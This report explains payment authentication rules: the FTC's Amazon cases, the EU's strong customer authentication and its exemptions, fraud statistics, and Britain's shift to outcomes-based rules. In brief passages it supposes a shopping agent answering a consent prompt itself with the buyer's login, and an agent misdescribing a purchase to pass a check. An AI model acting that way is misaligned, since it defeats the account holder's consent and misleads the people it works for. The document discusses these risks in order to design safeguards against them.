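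The FTC's case against Amazon concerned Prime, a paid membership that charges customers repeatedly until they cancel. The FTC alleged that many customers pressed a button to finish an ordinary order without being warned that it would also start a subscription, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case*. Amazon settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of a jury trial, and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each.

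Amazon must now get express informed consent before charging for Prime, and must explain the terms before it collects billing details, according to Alston & Bird (2025). It must offer a clear button for declining, in place of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and let people cancel by the method they used to sign up. Amazon also pays for an independent monitor, but says the settlement mostly describes pages it already had (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule on cancelling subscriptions that would have covered other companies too.

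### How well late enforcement worked

Enforcement was slow. Amazon charged customers for in-app purchases for two years and seven months before asking for their informed consent, and parents could not claim refunds under the court's order until 2017. The Prime case took longer. The FTC argued that the sign-up pages had broken the law since 2014, and alleged that executives rejected clearer ones between 2017 and 2022. Amazon changed the pages in 2022, while the FTC was investigating, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. In both cases Amazon made the main changes before the final order, so the investigation seems to have had more effect than the order.

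The payments were small beside the companies' income. Apple's $32.5 million, which was a refund rather than a fine, equalled less than two hours of its 2012 sales. Fortune (2016) reported that Coughenour rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum from Amazon and set up a claims process instead, so Amazon would refund only parents who applied. Even the $2.5 billion for Prime was less than three weeks of revenue from Amazon's subscription services, which took in over $12 billion in one quarter of 2025. A company that expected to pay such amounts years later would have had little financial reason to add a confirmation step early.

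The restored steps lasted for at least a few years, perhaps partly because they inconvenienced the stores so little, since customers who disliked passwords could turn them off. Apple's order runs for 20 years, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $16,000 at the 2014 rate. But complainants have since accused Apple of breaching the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Complaint to the FTC Alleging Apple Misled Parents*.

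### From a child with a tablet to an agent with a budget

An agent's standing authorisation is permission given once that covers later charges without a new approval. It resembles the open password period. In both, the account holder acts once, a child or a program makes the later choices, and the seller earns more when more purchases follow. Ramirez and Brill wrote that the rule against unauthorised charges applies whatever the technology. Regardless of how US payment law treats agents, a provider that took approval of one order as permission for others, without saying so, would be doing much what Apple did. A promise of refunds probably wouldn't excuse it, judging by the Amazon ruling.

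But the parents didn't know they had given any permission, whereas someone who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries knows this and chose the amount. The FTC's reasoning against Apple is consistent with that arrangement if the terms are clear and the buyer can withdraw permission.

Apple's period was short but had no spending limit, while an agent's permission might last for months under a cap. A cap on each purchase doesn't limit total spending. Under Amazon's $20 threshold, a child could make 30 purchases of $19.99, nearly $600 in total, without a password. A monthly cap would have stopped that.

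Unlike a child buying acorns in a game, an agent should also be choosing what the buyer wants, so more of its purchases should be welcome. But its mistakes may be harder to spot. A parent who sees a $99.99 charge for acorns on a statement knows something went wrong, whereas a charge for the wrong groceries from the usual shop looks like any other grocery bill.

A password prompt could at least make a child ask a parent. An agent with the buyer's login details may be able to answer the prompt itself, which would leave a record of approval even though the account holder saw nothing. To get real consent, the provider would have to send the request somewhere the agent can't respond, such as an app on the buyer's phone that the agent doesn't control.

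## Europe's strong customer authentication and its exemptions

American regulators dealt with unwanted in-app charges one company at a time, years after the first complaints. The European Union instead passed a law requiring every bank and payment firm to check who is using an account. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when someone logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. For online payments, the check covers who is paying, how much, and to whom, but not what they are buying. Merchants and payment firms fought the detailed rules from the first full draft and won exemptions that let firms skip the check under certain conditions.

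### Two factors, one amount, one payee

PSD2 recognises three kinds of proof: knowledge (something only the user knows, such as a password), possession (something only the user has, such as a phone registered with the bank) and inherence (something the user is, such as a fingerprint). Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires at least two of these kinds, and they must be independent, so that a thief who steals one doesn't also get the other. A password plus a memorable date fails because both are knowledge. A card number and the security code printed on the card don't count either, since anyone who has seen the card can copy them.

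The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) adds dynamic linking for online payments, which ties the buyer's approval to one amount and one payee. The buyer must see both, and the bank's system then produces an authentication code specific to them, which becomes invalid if either changes. A bank can generate this code by running the amount, the payee's name and a secret key through a cryptographic function. If malware replaces the shop's account with a thief's after the buyer has approved the payment, the code no longer matches and the payment fails.

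Dynamic linking is the closest thing in European payments law to a confirmation. The buyer must be shown the total and the seller's name, which are usually enough to confirm the purchase of a single pair of shoes, but not a weekly grocery order. The supermarket still needs a new approval if it substitutes a more expensive brand and the total rises above what the buyer approved, though it can charge less without one.

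### A card payment through 3-D Secure

In an online card payment, the buyer is on the merchant's page, but only the issuer can check the buyer's fingerprint or phone. The card networks connect the merchant and the issuer with a system called 3-D Secure.

When the buyer of the €100 shoes presses the pay button, the merchant's processor sends an authentication request through the card network to the issuer. The request contains the amount, the merchant's name and details such as the delivery address and the kind of device. The issuer compares these with what it knows about the customer. If it requires the full check, it sends the buyer a prompt, typically in the bank's app, showing the amount and the merchant's name. The buyer unlocks the app with a fingerprint and approves the payment, which proves both possession (the phone) and inherence (the fingerprint). A buyer without the app might instead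 type a password and a code from a text message.

The issuer then sends the processor a cryptographic proof that the check succeeded. The processor attaches the proof to the ordinary authorisation request, and the issuer verifies it before approving the payment.

Merchants lose sales at the authentication prompt. The buyer's phone may be in another room, the text message may come late, or the buyer may have forgotten the password. An issuer can instead authenticate a payment from the data alone, without contacting the buyer, which the industry calls a frictionless flow. In Europe, the issuer may do this only if an exemption applies or the payment falls outside the strong customer authentication rule.

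The merchant's acquirer can also request an exemption, either in the 3-D Secure request or by skipping 3-D Secure and flagging the exemption in the authorisation request. The issuer makes the final decision. If it refuses, it returns a soft decline, and the merchant must then send the buyer through the full check. This takes longer than starting with the check, so an acquirer that requests exemptions too often may lose the sales it hoped to save.

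### The ways round the full check

| Route | Full check needed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | After the cumulative cap | €30 per payment, with a cap of €100 or five payments since the last check |
| Trusted beneficiary | When the buyer adds the merchant to a list at the bank | None on the amount |
| Recurring payment | On the first payment, or when the terms change | Same amount and same payee each time |
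| Transaction risk analysis | None, if the payment looks safe | €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |
| Merchant-initiated transaction (outside the rule) | When the buyer agrees to the mandate online | None set by the rule |

The low-value exemption resembles Amazon's $20 password threshold for in-app purchases, but with a cumulative cap. In the wording the European Commission adopted, the €100 cap counts earlier payments since the last full check. Four payments of €30 can therefore go through without a check, and the fifth triggers one because the earlier payments add up to €120. An issuer can choose to count payments instead of euros. Only the issuer sees the running total, so a merchant can't know in advance whether a €25 order will trigger the check.

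The trusted beneficiaries exemption is the most generous by value. Once a buyer has passed a full check to add a merchant to a list of trusted merchants at their bank, the bank can let their payments to that merchant through without a check, whatever the amount. The merchant can't add itself to the list, and the bank doesn't have to offer one. The exemption is sensible for a shop the buyer uses every week, but it leaves them relying on the shop's own login, because a thief who gets into their shop account faces no further check at the bank.

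The recurring exemption suits a €9.99 music subscription. The subscriber goes through the full check once, and later payments skip it as long as the amount and payee stay the same. An electricity bill doesn't qualify because the amount changes every month.

Bills like that usually go through as merchant-initiated transactions, which the merchant starts under an earlier agreement while the buyer is absent. These fall outside the rule, so they need no exemption. PSD2 requires the check when the payer starts a payment, and here the merchant starts it. The buyer passes a full check when setting up the mandate online, and the merchant can then charge varying amounts at varying times. Orders by post or telephone are also outside the rule.

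An exempt payment is limited by a cap, a fixed amount, a fraud condition or at least the buyer's instruction to the bank, while a merchant-initiated payment is limited only by the terms of the mandate, which the merchant usually writes. A merchant who finds the exemptions awkward therefore has a reason to describe a payment as merchant-initiated even when the buyer is at the checkout.

### Earning the right to skip

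Transaction risk analysis is the exemption that merchants wanted most, and it has the most elaborate conditions. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the regulation's third chapter, a provider may skip the check on a remote payment that its monitoring identifies as low risk. The monitoring has to look for things like unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, signs of malware or a strange location. The provider's own record matters as well, and the regulation measures it with a fraud rate:

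fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

Both values cover a rolling 90 days and include payments that passed the full check. The provider's rate must be at or below a reference rate, which is lower for larger payments. Rates are in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent.

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Fraud allowed per €100 million of card payments |
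|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 13 basis points | 1.5 basis points | €130,000 |
| €250 | 6 basis points | 1 basis point | €60,000 |
| €500 | 1 basis point | 0.5 basis points | €10,000 |

Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €120,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.12%, or 12 basis points, so it may skip the check on low-risk payments only up to €100. To raise that limit to €250, it would have to halve its fraud to €60,000, or 6 basis points. Above €500, the exemption isn't available at any fraud rate.

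The provider also has to monitor fraud after it starts skipping checks. At 12 basis points, it has room for only €10,000 more fraud before it passes 13. If it exempts €20 million of payments that it used to check, a rise of more than 5 basis points in fraud on those payments would take it past 13. A provider that stays above the reference rate for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption at that level until its fraud rate has been back within the limit for a quarter.

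Tying the exemption to fraud rates gives firms a commercial reason to keep fraud low. An acquirer that gets its fraud rate down to 6 basis points can offer its merchants fewer interruptions on orders up to €250, while a rival at 12 can't. The acquirer may also reserve the exemption for merchants with little fraud, giving them a reason to screen their own orders. Better fraud detection therefore brings in business as well as preventing losses, and the regulator doesn't have to specify the methods.

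A merchant's own interest would not produce such low rates. Suppose the shop from the earlier arithmetic has a margin of 18% and loses 3% of its buyers at the bank's check. The check then costs the shop 3% × 18%, or 0.54% of the value of its orders. If the check stops all fraud and each fraudulent order would cost the shop its full price, the shop gains from skipping the check until fraud reaches 54 basis points. The regulation stops the shop's acquirer from skipping it at 13 basis points, and at 1 for orders between €250 and €500. The shop's numbers are invented, and the acquirer's rate is an average over many merchants, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the low rates are due in large part to the legal limit.

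However, the fraud rate would be a seriously incomplete measure for agent purchases because it leaves out mistakes. If the account holder accidentally approves the wrong coat, nobody has committed fraud, so the provider's rate doesn't rise. Firms therefore have no reason to prevent such mistakes, though they have a strong reason to keep thieves out. A similar exemption for agents would have to use another measure, such as the share of orders that buyers return or dispute as unwanted.

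### Who pays when nobody checked

Under PSD2, a buyer whose provider didn't require SCA bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the buyer acted fraudulently. A merchant or acquirer that fails to accept SCA must compensate the buyer's provider for the damage. The card networks' rules settle most other questions of liability.

If a thief uses a stolen card number for an €80 order and the payment somehow passes the full check, the issuer normally bears the loss, because successful authentication shifts liability from the merchant to the issuer. The issuer also bears the loss if it chose to skip the check. If the acquirer asked for the exemption, the loss stays on the merchant's side, and acquirers generally pass it on to the merchant by contract.

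The party that chooses to skip the check usually pays for any fraud that results, so a merchant has to weigh that loss against the extra sales. The app stores that kept 30% of children's purchases largely had no such loss to consider. This arrangement is sound as far as fraud goes, but it works less well between merchants and their acquirer. The acquirer needs a low average fraud rate to keep the exemption, while each merchant pays only for its own frauds. A careless merchant can therefore raise the average and put the exemption at risk for all of the acquirer's customers.

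### How merchants and payment firms won the exemptions

PSD2 left the exemptions to the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that drafts technical standards for banks. The draft it published for consultation in August 2016 was strict. It set the low-value limit for online payments at €10 and had no exemption for transaction risk analysis. The authority didn't think it could yet define what an adequate analysis must include.

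Retailers, card networks and payment firms objected that this would put a full check on nearly every online order, including many from regular customers whom the merchant had reason to trust. The authority received 224 responses, in which it counted more than 300 separate concerns and requests for clarification. In February 2017 it published a final draft that raised the €10 limit to €30 and added the risk-analysis exemption with its three fraud thresholds. The Commission made further changes, including an exemption for secure corporate payment systems, and adopted the regulation that November.

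The industry got much of what it asked for, but on a measurable condition. Many firms would have preferred to judge for themselves which payments were risky. Under the final text, they must calculate their fraud rate and have it audited every year, and they lose the exemption if the rate gets too high. Without the lobbying, customers would probably have faced more prompts and abandoned more purchases where fraud was already rare, so the pressure seems to have improved the rule in this case.

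The delays that followed are harder to defend. Financial Institutions News reported when the Commission published the regulation that it would apply from 14 September 2019, which gave firms 18 months. By June 2019 many merchants still hadn't installed a suitable version of 3-D Secure. Many issuers were relying on card details plus a code sent by text message, and the European Banking Authority had just made clear that this counted as only one factor. The Authority allowed national supervisors to give firms more time, and in October it set a new deadline of 31 December 2020 for online card payments. The law had not changed, but supervisors held off enforcing it, and some phased in enforcement during 2021.

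Firms got this delay because so many shops and banks weren't ready that enforcing the rule on time would have meant refusing a large number of genuine payments, which no supervisor wanted. Regulators could more easily require a confirmation step from shopping agents while agents' share of online commerce is still below 1% than after millions of shops have built checkouts without it.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

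The EU is close to passing a regulation that would replace most of these rules. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached agreement in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The committee approved the text again on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

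Signature and publication would follow. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's note *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication. Most of it applies 21 months later, in October 2028 at the earliest. Until then, PSD2 and the 2017 regulation continue to apply.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the agreed text. Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the aims of the binding articles, describe SCA as highly successful in reducing fraud and keep its requirements largely unchanged. Buyers must still see the amount and payee of an online payment. One change is that both elements may come from the inherence category, such as a face and a voice, if this doesn't lower security.

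#### Merchant-initiated payments and refunds

The text clearly defines merchant-initiated transactions, because firms have understood the term differently and some have abused it. As in current practice, the buyer goes through SCA when setting up the mandate but not for later charges. A charge can skip SCA only if the merchant starts it "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", so a payment the customer makes by pressing a pay button doesn't qualify. The recitals also rule out using an acquirer outside the EU to avoid SCA.

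The dispute over refunds was more important. Someone who pays by direct debit in euros can reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason. In 2023 the Commission proposed extending this right to merchant-initiated card payments. The Council of the European Union and Parliament rejected the idea, and the agreed text keeps the unconditional right for direct debits alone. For other charges, buyers have to rely on a narrower right, which under PSD2 covers a charge whose exact amount they hadn't authorised and which was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A gym member who normally pays about €30 and is charged €90 might qualify, but a member who agreed to pay €30 every month and forgot to cancel would not.

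Merchants reasonably objected to unconditional refunds, since a customer could watch films for two months and then take the money back. But an easy refund would also have made up for the missing approval. The buyer now gets neither a prompt before each charge nor an automatic right to reverse it afterwards, and so depends heavily on how clearly the mandate states what the merchant may charge.

The new regulation offers a similar arrangement for bank transfers. A buyer could agree with a merchant on how often it may request payment and how much, then instruct the bank to pay requests within those limits. The instruction would require a full check, but the bank could then make transfers of varying amounts without another one. The instruction also refers to the limits, whereas under a card mandate the bank may know very little about what the buyer agreed to. This option becomes available when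 the regulation enters into force, well before the main rules apply.

#### Wallets that do the bank's checking

In delegated authentication, another firm performs the check for the issuer. Phone wallets already do this when they verify a fingerprint before paying with a stored card. Under the agreed text, a wallet operator that verifies SCA elements must have an outsourcing agreement with the issuer. The issuer remains fully liable if the wallet fails to apply SCA, and it may audit the operator's security. The issuer will also have to apply SCA when a customer adds a card to a wallet remotely.

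Making the issuer liable protects the buyer, who can go to one familiar firm for a refund. It is less certain to make wallet providers careful. A small bank can hardly threaten to withdraw its cards from a wallet that most of its customers use, and its right to an audit may give it little leverage over a company many times its size. The text makes technical providers and card networks liable when they fail to provide services needed for SCA, but only for direct financial damage up to the amount of the transaction.

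#### People without smartphones

The Council of the European Union's text acknowledges that SCA made it impossible for some people to pay online. Under the new rules, providers must offer several free ways of passing the check that suit people with disabilities, older people and people with few digital skills, and they must not require customers to have a smartphone. Any rule that made buyers approve an agent's purchases in a phone app would create the same difficulty. A bank might also have to offer a small code-generating device or an automated phone call, which merchants may find even slower than the app.

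#### Limits that customers set, and exemptions still to be written

The Portugal Brief explains that customers will also be able to set a maximum per transaction or per period for each payment method, which the bank can't change on its own. If a customer raises a limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, which is four hours by default. Customers can shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change is delayed too. The measure is meant to stop fraudsters who talk people into emptying their accounts. It would also restrain a program that had obtained the customer's login, because the bank applies the limit however many purchases the program makes, and the delay gives the customer some time to notice.

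The Council of the European Union's text leaves the exemptions to new technical standards, which the European Banking Authority will draft. For transaction risk analysis, the standards are to clarify audit requirements and better define what providers must monitor, because the negotiators want more providers to use the exemption. The regulation doesn't fix the thresholds of 13, 6 and 1 basis points, so merchants and payment firms will have another chance to argue for looser ones.

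The authority will also have to consider letting providers report the fraud they alone are liable for. If that replaced the present measure, a provider could lower its rate by shifting losses to someone else without preventing any fraud. For example, an acquirer whose payments mostly went through the full check could leave out the frauds that issuers had paid for. The present rate is cruder, but a provider can improve it only by having less fraud in its payments, whoever bears the loss.

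## What the rule did to fraud and sales, and why Britain is replacing it

Fraud's share of French online card spending roughly halved between 2020 and 2025, according to OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the yearly report of France's payment security observatory. During that period, European countries began fully enforcing strong customer authentication (SCA), which the EU's regulators call one of the most effective tools against fraud. Merchants blame it for lost sales, which are harder to measure. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU, but its government now considers the friction SCA adds burdensome and wants the financial regulator to write a replacement.

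### Card fraud with and without the check

The newest figures for the whole European Economic Area (EEA) come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). They compiled it from payment firms' own returns for 2022 to 2024. The EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

Fraud on EEA cards came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of card spending. Buyers passed the full check for 64% of card spending but only 40% of payments, mainly because tapping a card in a shop usually doesn't require it. Within the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high without the check as with it. When the merchant's acquirer was outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply, the rate without the check was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

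Those ratios combine in-person and remote payments, which carry very different risks. Fraud made up 0.7 basis points of in-person card spending and 9.1 basis points of remote card spending. For remote card payments made without the check, the EBA and ECB also give a fraud rate for each reason the check was skipped.

| Why the remote payment skipped the check | Fraud in basis points, second half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 |
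|---|---|---|
| Merchant on the buyer's trusted list | 19 | 2 |
| Secure corporate system | 0 | 2 |
| Transaction risk analysis | 11 | 8 |
| Low value | 9 | 11 |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 16 | 12 |
| Recurring payment | 13 | 13 |
| Reported as outside the rule for other reasons | 14 | 16 |

Payments that firms had judged to be low risk had a fraud rate slightly below the 9.1 average for all remote card payments. The rate for payments to trusted merchants was far lower, though it had been the highest in the table two years earlier. Charges made under an earlier agreement had a higher fraud rate than average.

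The last group, which made up 26% of remote card payments without the check in 2024, did worst. The EBA and ECB want further investigation of whether firms are applying the rule correctly.

In France, the fraud rate on merchant-initiated charges fell from 31 basis points in 2024 to 22 in 2025. OSMP suspects that much of the remaining fraud comes from commercial disputes, such as when customers deny having taken out a subscription and report the charge as fraud. By the end of 2026, France's large banking groups are due to let merchants use the 3-D Secure window to show a subscription's price, billing frequency and end date. Customers will then see the terms when they approve them, which should prevent some disputes and make others easier to settle.

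### Why the gap isn't the effect of the check

Banks and merchants choose which payments to check, partly by how risky they look, so these figures don't show that the check halves card fraud. Bank transfers, for example, had a higher fraud rate with the check than without it, but the check is very unlikely to have caused the extra fraud. Many of the transfers that skip the check go between a customer's own accounts or through secure company systems, which criminals seldom target.

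French card data have the same problem. Among domestic online payments in 2025, fraud was 6 basis points on those that went through 3-D Secure with the full check, 3 on those that went through 3-D Secure without it, and 13 on those that used neither. The check appears to double fraud in one comparison and halve it in the other, probably because firms are good at picking safe payments to exempt, while the payments outside 3-D Secure are a different and riskier mixture, mostly merchant-initiated charges.

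Comparisons between countries can overstate the effect of SCA. The EBA and ECB found that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher for payments to merchants outside the EEA than for domestic ones, and suggest the lack of an SCA requirement as a possible reason. But the fraud rate on remote payments with French cards was 7.2 basis points within France, 22.7 elsewhere in the EEA and 62.2 outside it. The rate roughly triples between the first two groups, even though the same SCA rule covers both. The lack of a requirement probably explains at most the further 2.7-fold increase outside the EEA.

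The fall in fraud over time is better evidence. The fraud rate on French domestic remote payments has more than halved since 2020, and the timing fits the rule. But other things also changed in those years. From June 2024, for example, the French observatory pushed issuers to refuse more of the payments that bypass 3-D Secure. A fair test would require the check for a random half of payments of equal risk. Without one, the evidence suggests that SCA reduced card fraud substantially but doesn't show by how much.

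### Payments that the victim approves

Authentication can stop a thief who has stolen a card number, but it does much less when the thief persuades the account holder to pay. In a typical case, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud team, says the customer's savings are in danger and talks them through moving the money to a "safe" account. Every part of the check works as designed when the customer opens the bank's app, sees the correct amount and payee, and approves the transfer with a fingerprint.

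Manipulation of this kind made up 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, against €76 for a fraudulent card payment. Payment fraud of all kinds rose 17% to €4.2 billion, including €2.5 billion in transfers. In a press release on the figures, EBA (2025) concluded that SCA remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation requires new measures.

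In France, OSMP estimated fraud by manipulation at €516 million in 2025, up 34% in a year. That was 42% of all payment fraud, compared with 22% in 2021. The estimate is rough because it counts all fraud on online-banking transfers and on card payments that passed the check, including some cases in which a thief got into the account without the customer's help. The growth in 2025 came from transfers, while the card portion stayed at €140 million. SCA may have caused some of the rise since 2021, because a criminal who can no longer use a stolen card number has more reason to call its owner.

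Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in fraud losses on transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of losses on cards. The EBA and ECB suggest one reason may be that banks treat every payment that passed SCA as authorised, and PSD2's refund right covers only unauthorised payments. Banks can then cite a check meant to protect customers as grounds for refusing them a refund. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in payment fraud losses in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise*.

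The share of fraud losses that customers bear also varies by country, even under the same directive. Irish payment firms covered more than 80% of card fraud losses in 2024, while customers bore most of them in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would narrow one gap by entitling customers to a refund if a caller impersonating their bank defrauds them.

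Some newer defences look for signs of a scam instead of asking for more proof of identity. Certain French banking apps detect whether the customer is on a phone call while approving a payment. Since October 2025, banks have also been able to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. Both measures are aimed at customers who have been misled about a payment, which a fingerprint check can't detect. An agent that misdescribes a purchase would get past that check just as a scammer does.

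### What the check cost in sales

The most careful study of lost sales predates the rule. *Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience* (Ardizzi, 2017), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, used the central bank's data from around 50 banks and card companies, which handled 80% of Italy's online credit card payments. It examined how online spending per card changed between 2011 and 2016 as 3-D Secure covered a larger share of each issuer's payments. For every percentage point that this share rose, spending per card was about 0.3% lower.

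Taken literally, the estimates imply that moving from no 3-D Secure to complete coverage would cut online spending per card by 29%, which is almost certainly too much. The same approach implies that it would reduce the share of cards used online by about 10 percentage points, when the average share was only 12%. The results are more believable for small changes than for a complete switch.

Merchants probably lost less than card issuers did, because a shop still makes the sale when the buyer switches to another card. Ardizzi found signs that customers moved some of their spending to prepaid cards, which mostly didn't use 3-D Secure yet, although the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Buyers in those years also had to use passwords, text messages or code-generating devices, which are slower than a fingerprint in a banking app.

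Industry estimates are larger and harder to check. PayPal, which earns money on completed payments, told the European Banking Authority that buyers abandoned an additional 40% of transactions after 3-D Secure was introduced. Ardizzi points out that nobody can assess the figure because PayPal didn't publish its method in detail. Netcetera (2020), a company that sells authentication software, described a survey by the research firm Aite Group in which about half of respondents forecast that SCA would reduce online sales by 5%, and 31% feared a fall of more than 10%. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, wrote during the rollout that merchants' fears had proved justified.

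More recent figures come from Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026*. Ravelin also sells fraud prevention, so its data reflect its own customers.

| Region and measure | January to July 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 3-D Secure attempts that succeeded | 82% | 83% |
| Europe, prompts that buyers passed | 73% | 75% |
| Europe, attempts with no prompt | 66% | 62% |
| North America, 3-D Secure attempts that succeeded | 61% | 85% |

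European buyers saw more prompts in 2025 than in 2024, yet a slightly larger share of their payments succeeded. That share rose much more in North America, which suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on how well banks and merchants run the system, not just on buyers' patience. Familiarity may matter too. In the mid-2010s, the payment firm Adyen found that 3-D Secure raised conversion rates in some countries and lowered them in others.

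The 17% failure rate overstates the sales merchants lost, because some failed attempts come from thieves, whom the check is supposed to stop, and others come from buyers who try again or pay another way. Still, a quarter of prompts end in failure, which is a poor result for a step that most honest buyers should pass.

A small loss of sales can also outweigh the benefit to a merchant. Suppose SCA caused the whole fall in French online card fraud since 2020, about 12 basis points, and merchants would otherwise have paid for all of that fraud. For the shop with an 18% margin in the earlier example, the saving would equal the profit on 0.7% of sales, so the shop would lose more than it saved if more than seven buyers in a thousand gave up for good at the prompt. The check does better for the economy as a whole, because a buyer who gives up at one shop will often buy the same thing from another.

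Bank customers may object to extra checks less than merchants do. McConvey (2026) reports in *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* that Europeans are increasingly willing to accept them when they are clearly meant to prevent fraud. The article appeared in Biometric Update, a trade publication for the industry that supplies many of those checks.

### Britain moves the check out of legislation

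Britain wrote PSD2 into its own law as the Payment Services Regulations 2017, before it left the EU. In 2023 the government commissioned the independent Future of Payments Review, which found that the technical standards behind SCA had reduced fraud but caused burdensome friction for customers. The government's 2024 strategy for the sector, the National Payments Vision, called for a trusted, world-leading payments system built on newer technology.

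In July 2026 the UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* repeated the review's finding and confirmed that the government would revoke the SCA provisions in the 2017 regulations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks and payment firms, could then make "more outcomes-based rules". Such rules state the result a firm must achieve, such as low fraud, and let the firm choose the method.

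Revocation wouldn't necessarily abolish the check, because the FCA could propose to keep the existing requirements in its own rulebook. It could also propose to change them, and it could later loosen or tighten its rules without new legislation. The Treasury considers this an advantage because technology changes quickly, and it hopes Britain will lead in payments by AI agents.

The government does intend to keep in legislation the customer's right to notice and an explanation before a provider ends their contract, and it says it may do the same for other key rights. It evidently accepts that some protections are safer in statute, but doesn't count authentication among them.

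Britain has also added friction where fraud is growing, by letting banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam and need time to contact the customer. It is loosening the routine check on every buyer while allowing a much longer interruption for a few suspicious payments. This combination is sensible if banks can tell which payments are suspicious.

### The £100 contactless limit

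The FCA has already made one such change, to contactless payments in shops. Anyone holding a contactless card can spend with it without entering a PIN, so the old exemption limited each payment to £100 and set a cumulative cap after which the buyer had to enter the PIN. Phone wallets could go higher because unlocking the phone with a face or fingerprint counts as SCA, as the law firm Linklaters explains. Many people could therefore already tap for more than £100.

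The proposal came from a government drive for economic growth. In January 2025 the FCA wrote to the Prime Minister outlining about 50 measures, including a review of the limit. It then asked the public for views. The FCA said one option was to let firms with strong fraud controls set their own limits, as happens in the United States.

Most people who replied didn't want a change. According to Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, 78% of consumers who responded wanted to keep the £100 limit. Among industry respondents, 56% wanted to keep it and only 20% wanted to amend it. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, argued that a higher limit would bring little economic benefit, because the overwhelming majority of payments were well below £100, and would give thieves more reason to steal cards.

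Payments firms were asking to keep a step, which is unusual, probably because they cover the fraud losses when it's missing. In a statement quoted by Finextra, the FCA stressed that customers get a refund if someone else shops with their stolen card.

The FCA proposed to remove it anyway in September 2025. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* cited a UK Finance estimate that fraud cost 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. Payment Expert (2025) reported that the regulator also modelled a deliberately conservative scenario in which providers raised both the single and cumulative thresholds. A Lloyds executive told the publication that fraud detection would have to keep improving for the policy to work.

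The 1.3p figure is weak evidence for removing the limit, because it measures fraud while the limit applied. A stolen card was worth little to a thief who had to enter a PIN after a few purchases. It would be worth more if it could buy a £900 laptop with one tap, and past fraud rates can't show how many thieves would try that.

The FCA confirmed the change in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Electronic Payments International noted that the regulator called the old rules "red tape" despite an apparent lack of consumer demand for a new limit. According to Linklaters, a provider can now skip SCA on any contactless payment it identifies as low risk, for example because the payment fits the customer's normal behaviour. Lewis Silkin's *FCA consults on removing contactless payment limit* (2025) summarises the proposed guidance, which covers how firms can assess this risk and compare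 their fraud rates with the rest of the industry. Firms must have strong fraud controls and should consider letting customers set their own limits or switch contactless off, which many high street banks already allowed.

The FCA expected most firms to keep the £100 limit for the time being. It is unclear how many have raised it since.

### Fixed rules or outcomes

The best argument for outcomes-based rules is that a fixed limit doesn't separate safe payments from dangerous ones. Under the old limit, a regular customer's £101 supermarket bill needed a PIN, while a thief's first £99 purchase might not have. Inflation also makes any fixed amount stricter every year. Payment Expert (2025) reported that the FCA wants firms to be able to respond to changing prices and better fraud detection. The low fraud on exempted 3-D Secure payments in France suggests that firms can identify safe payments when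 they have good data and must cover the losses from their mistakes.

The main objection is that such rules are easier to erode. Under the old limit, a contactless payment of £150 without SCA clearly broke the rule. A supervisor who wants to act must now show that the bank's fraud controls were inadequate or that the payment wasn't low risk, which may take months and will often happen after customers have complained.

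Competition makes this worse. Payment Expert (2026) described the £100 limit as a shared baseline that left no firm at a disadvantage for having weaker fraud controls. A bank that raises its limit now advertises confidence in its controls, while a cautious bank's customers may wonder why they still need a PIN. The cautious bank may be right, but its customers use the PIN every week and will rarely see the fraud it prevents. Consumer Scotland also listed concerns that small firms may lack the resources to use the exemption and that inconsistent limits could confuse shoppers and retailers.

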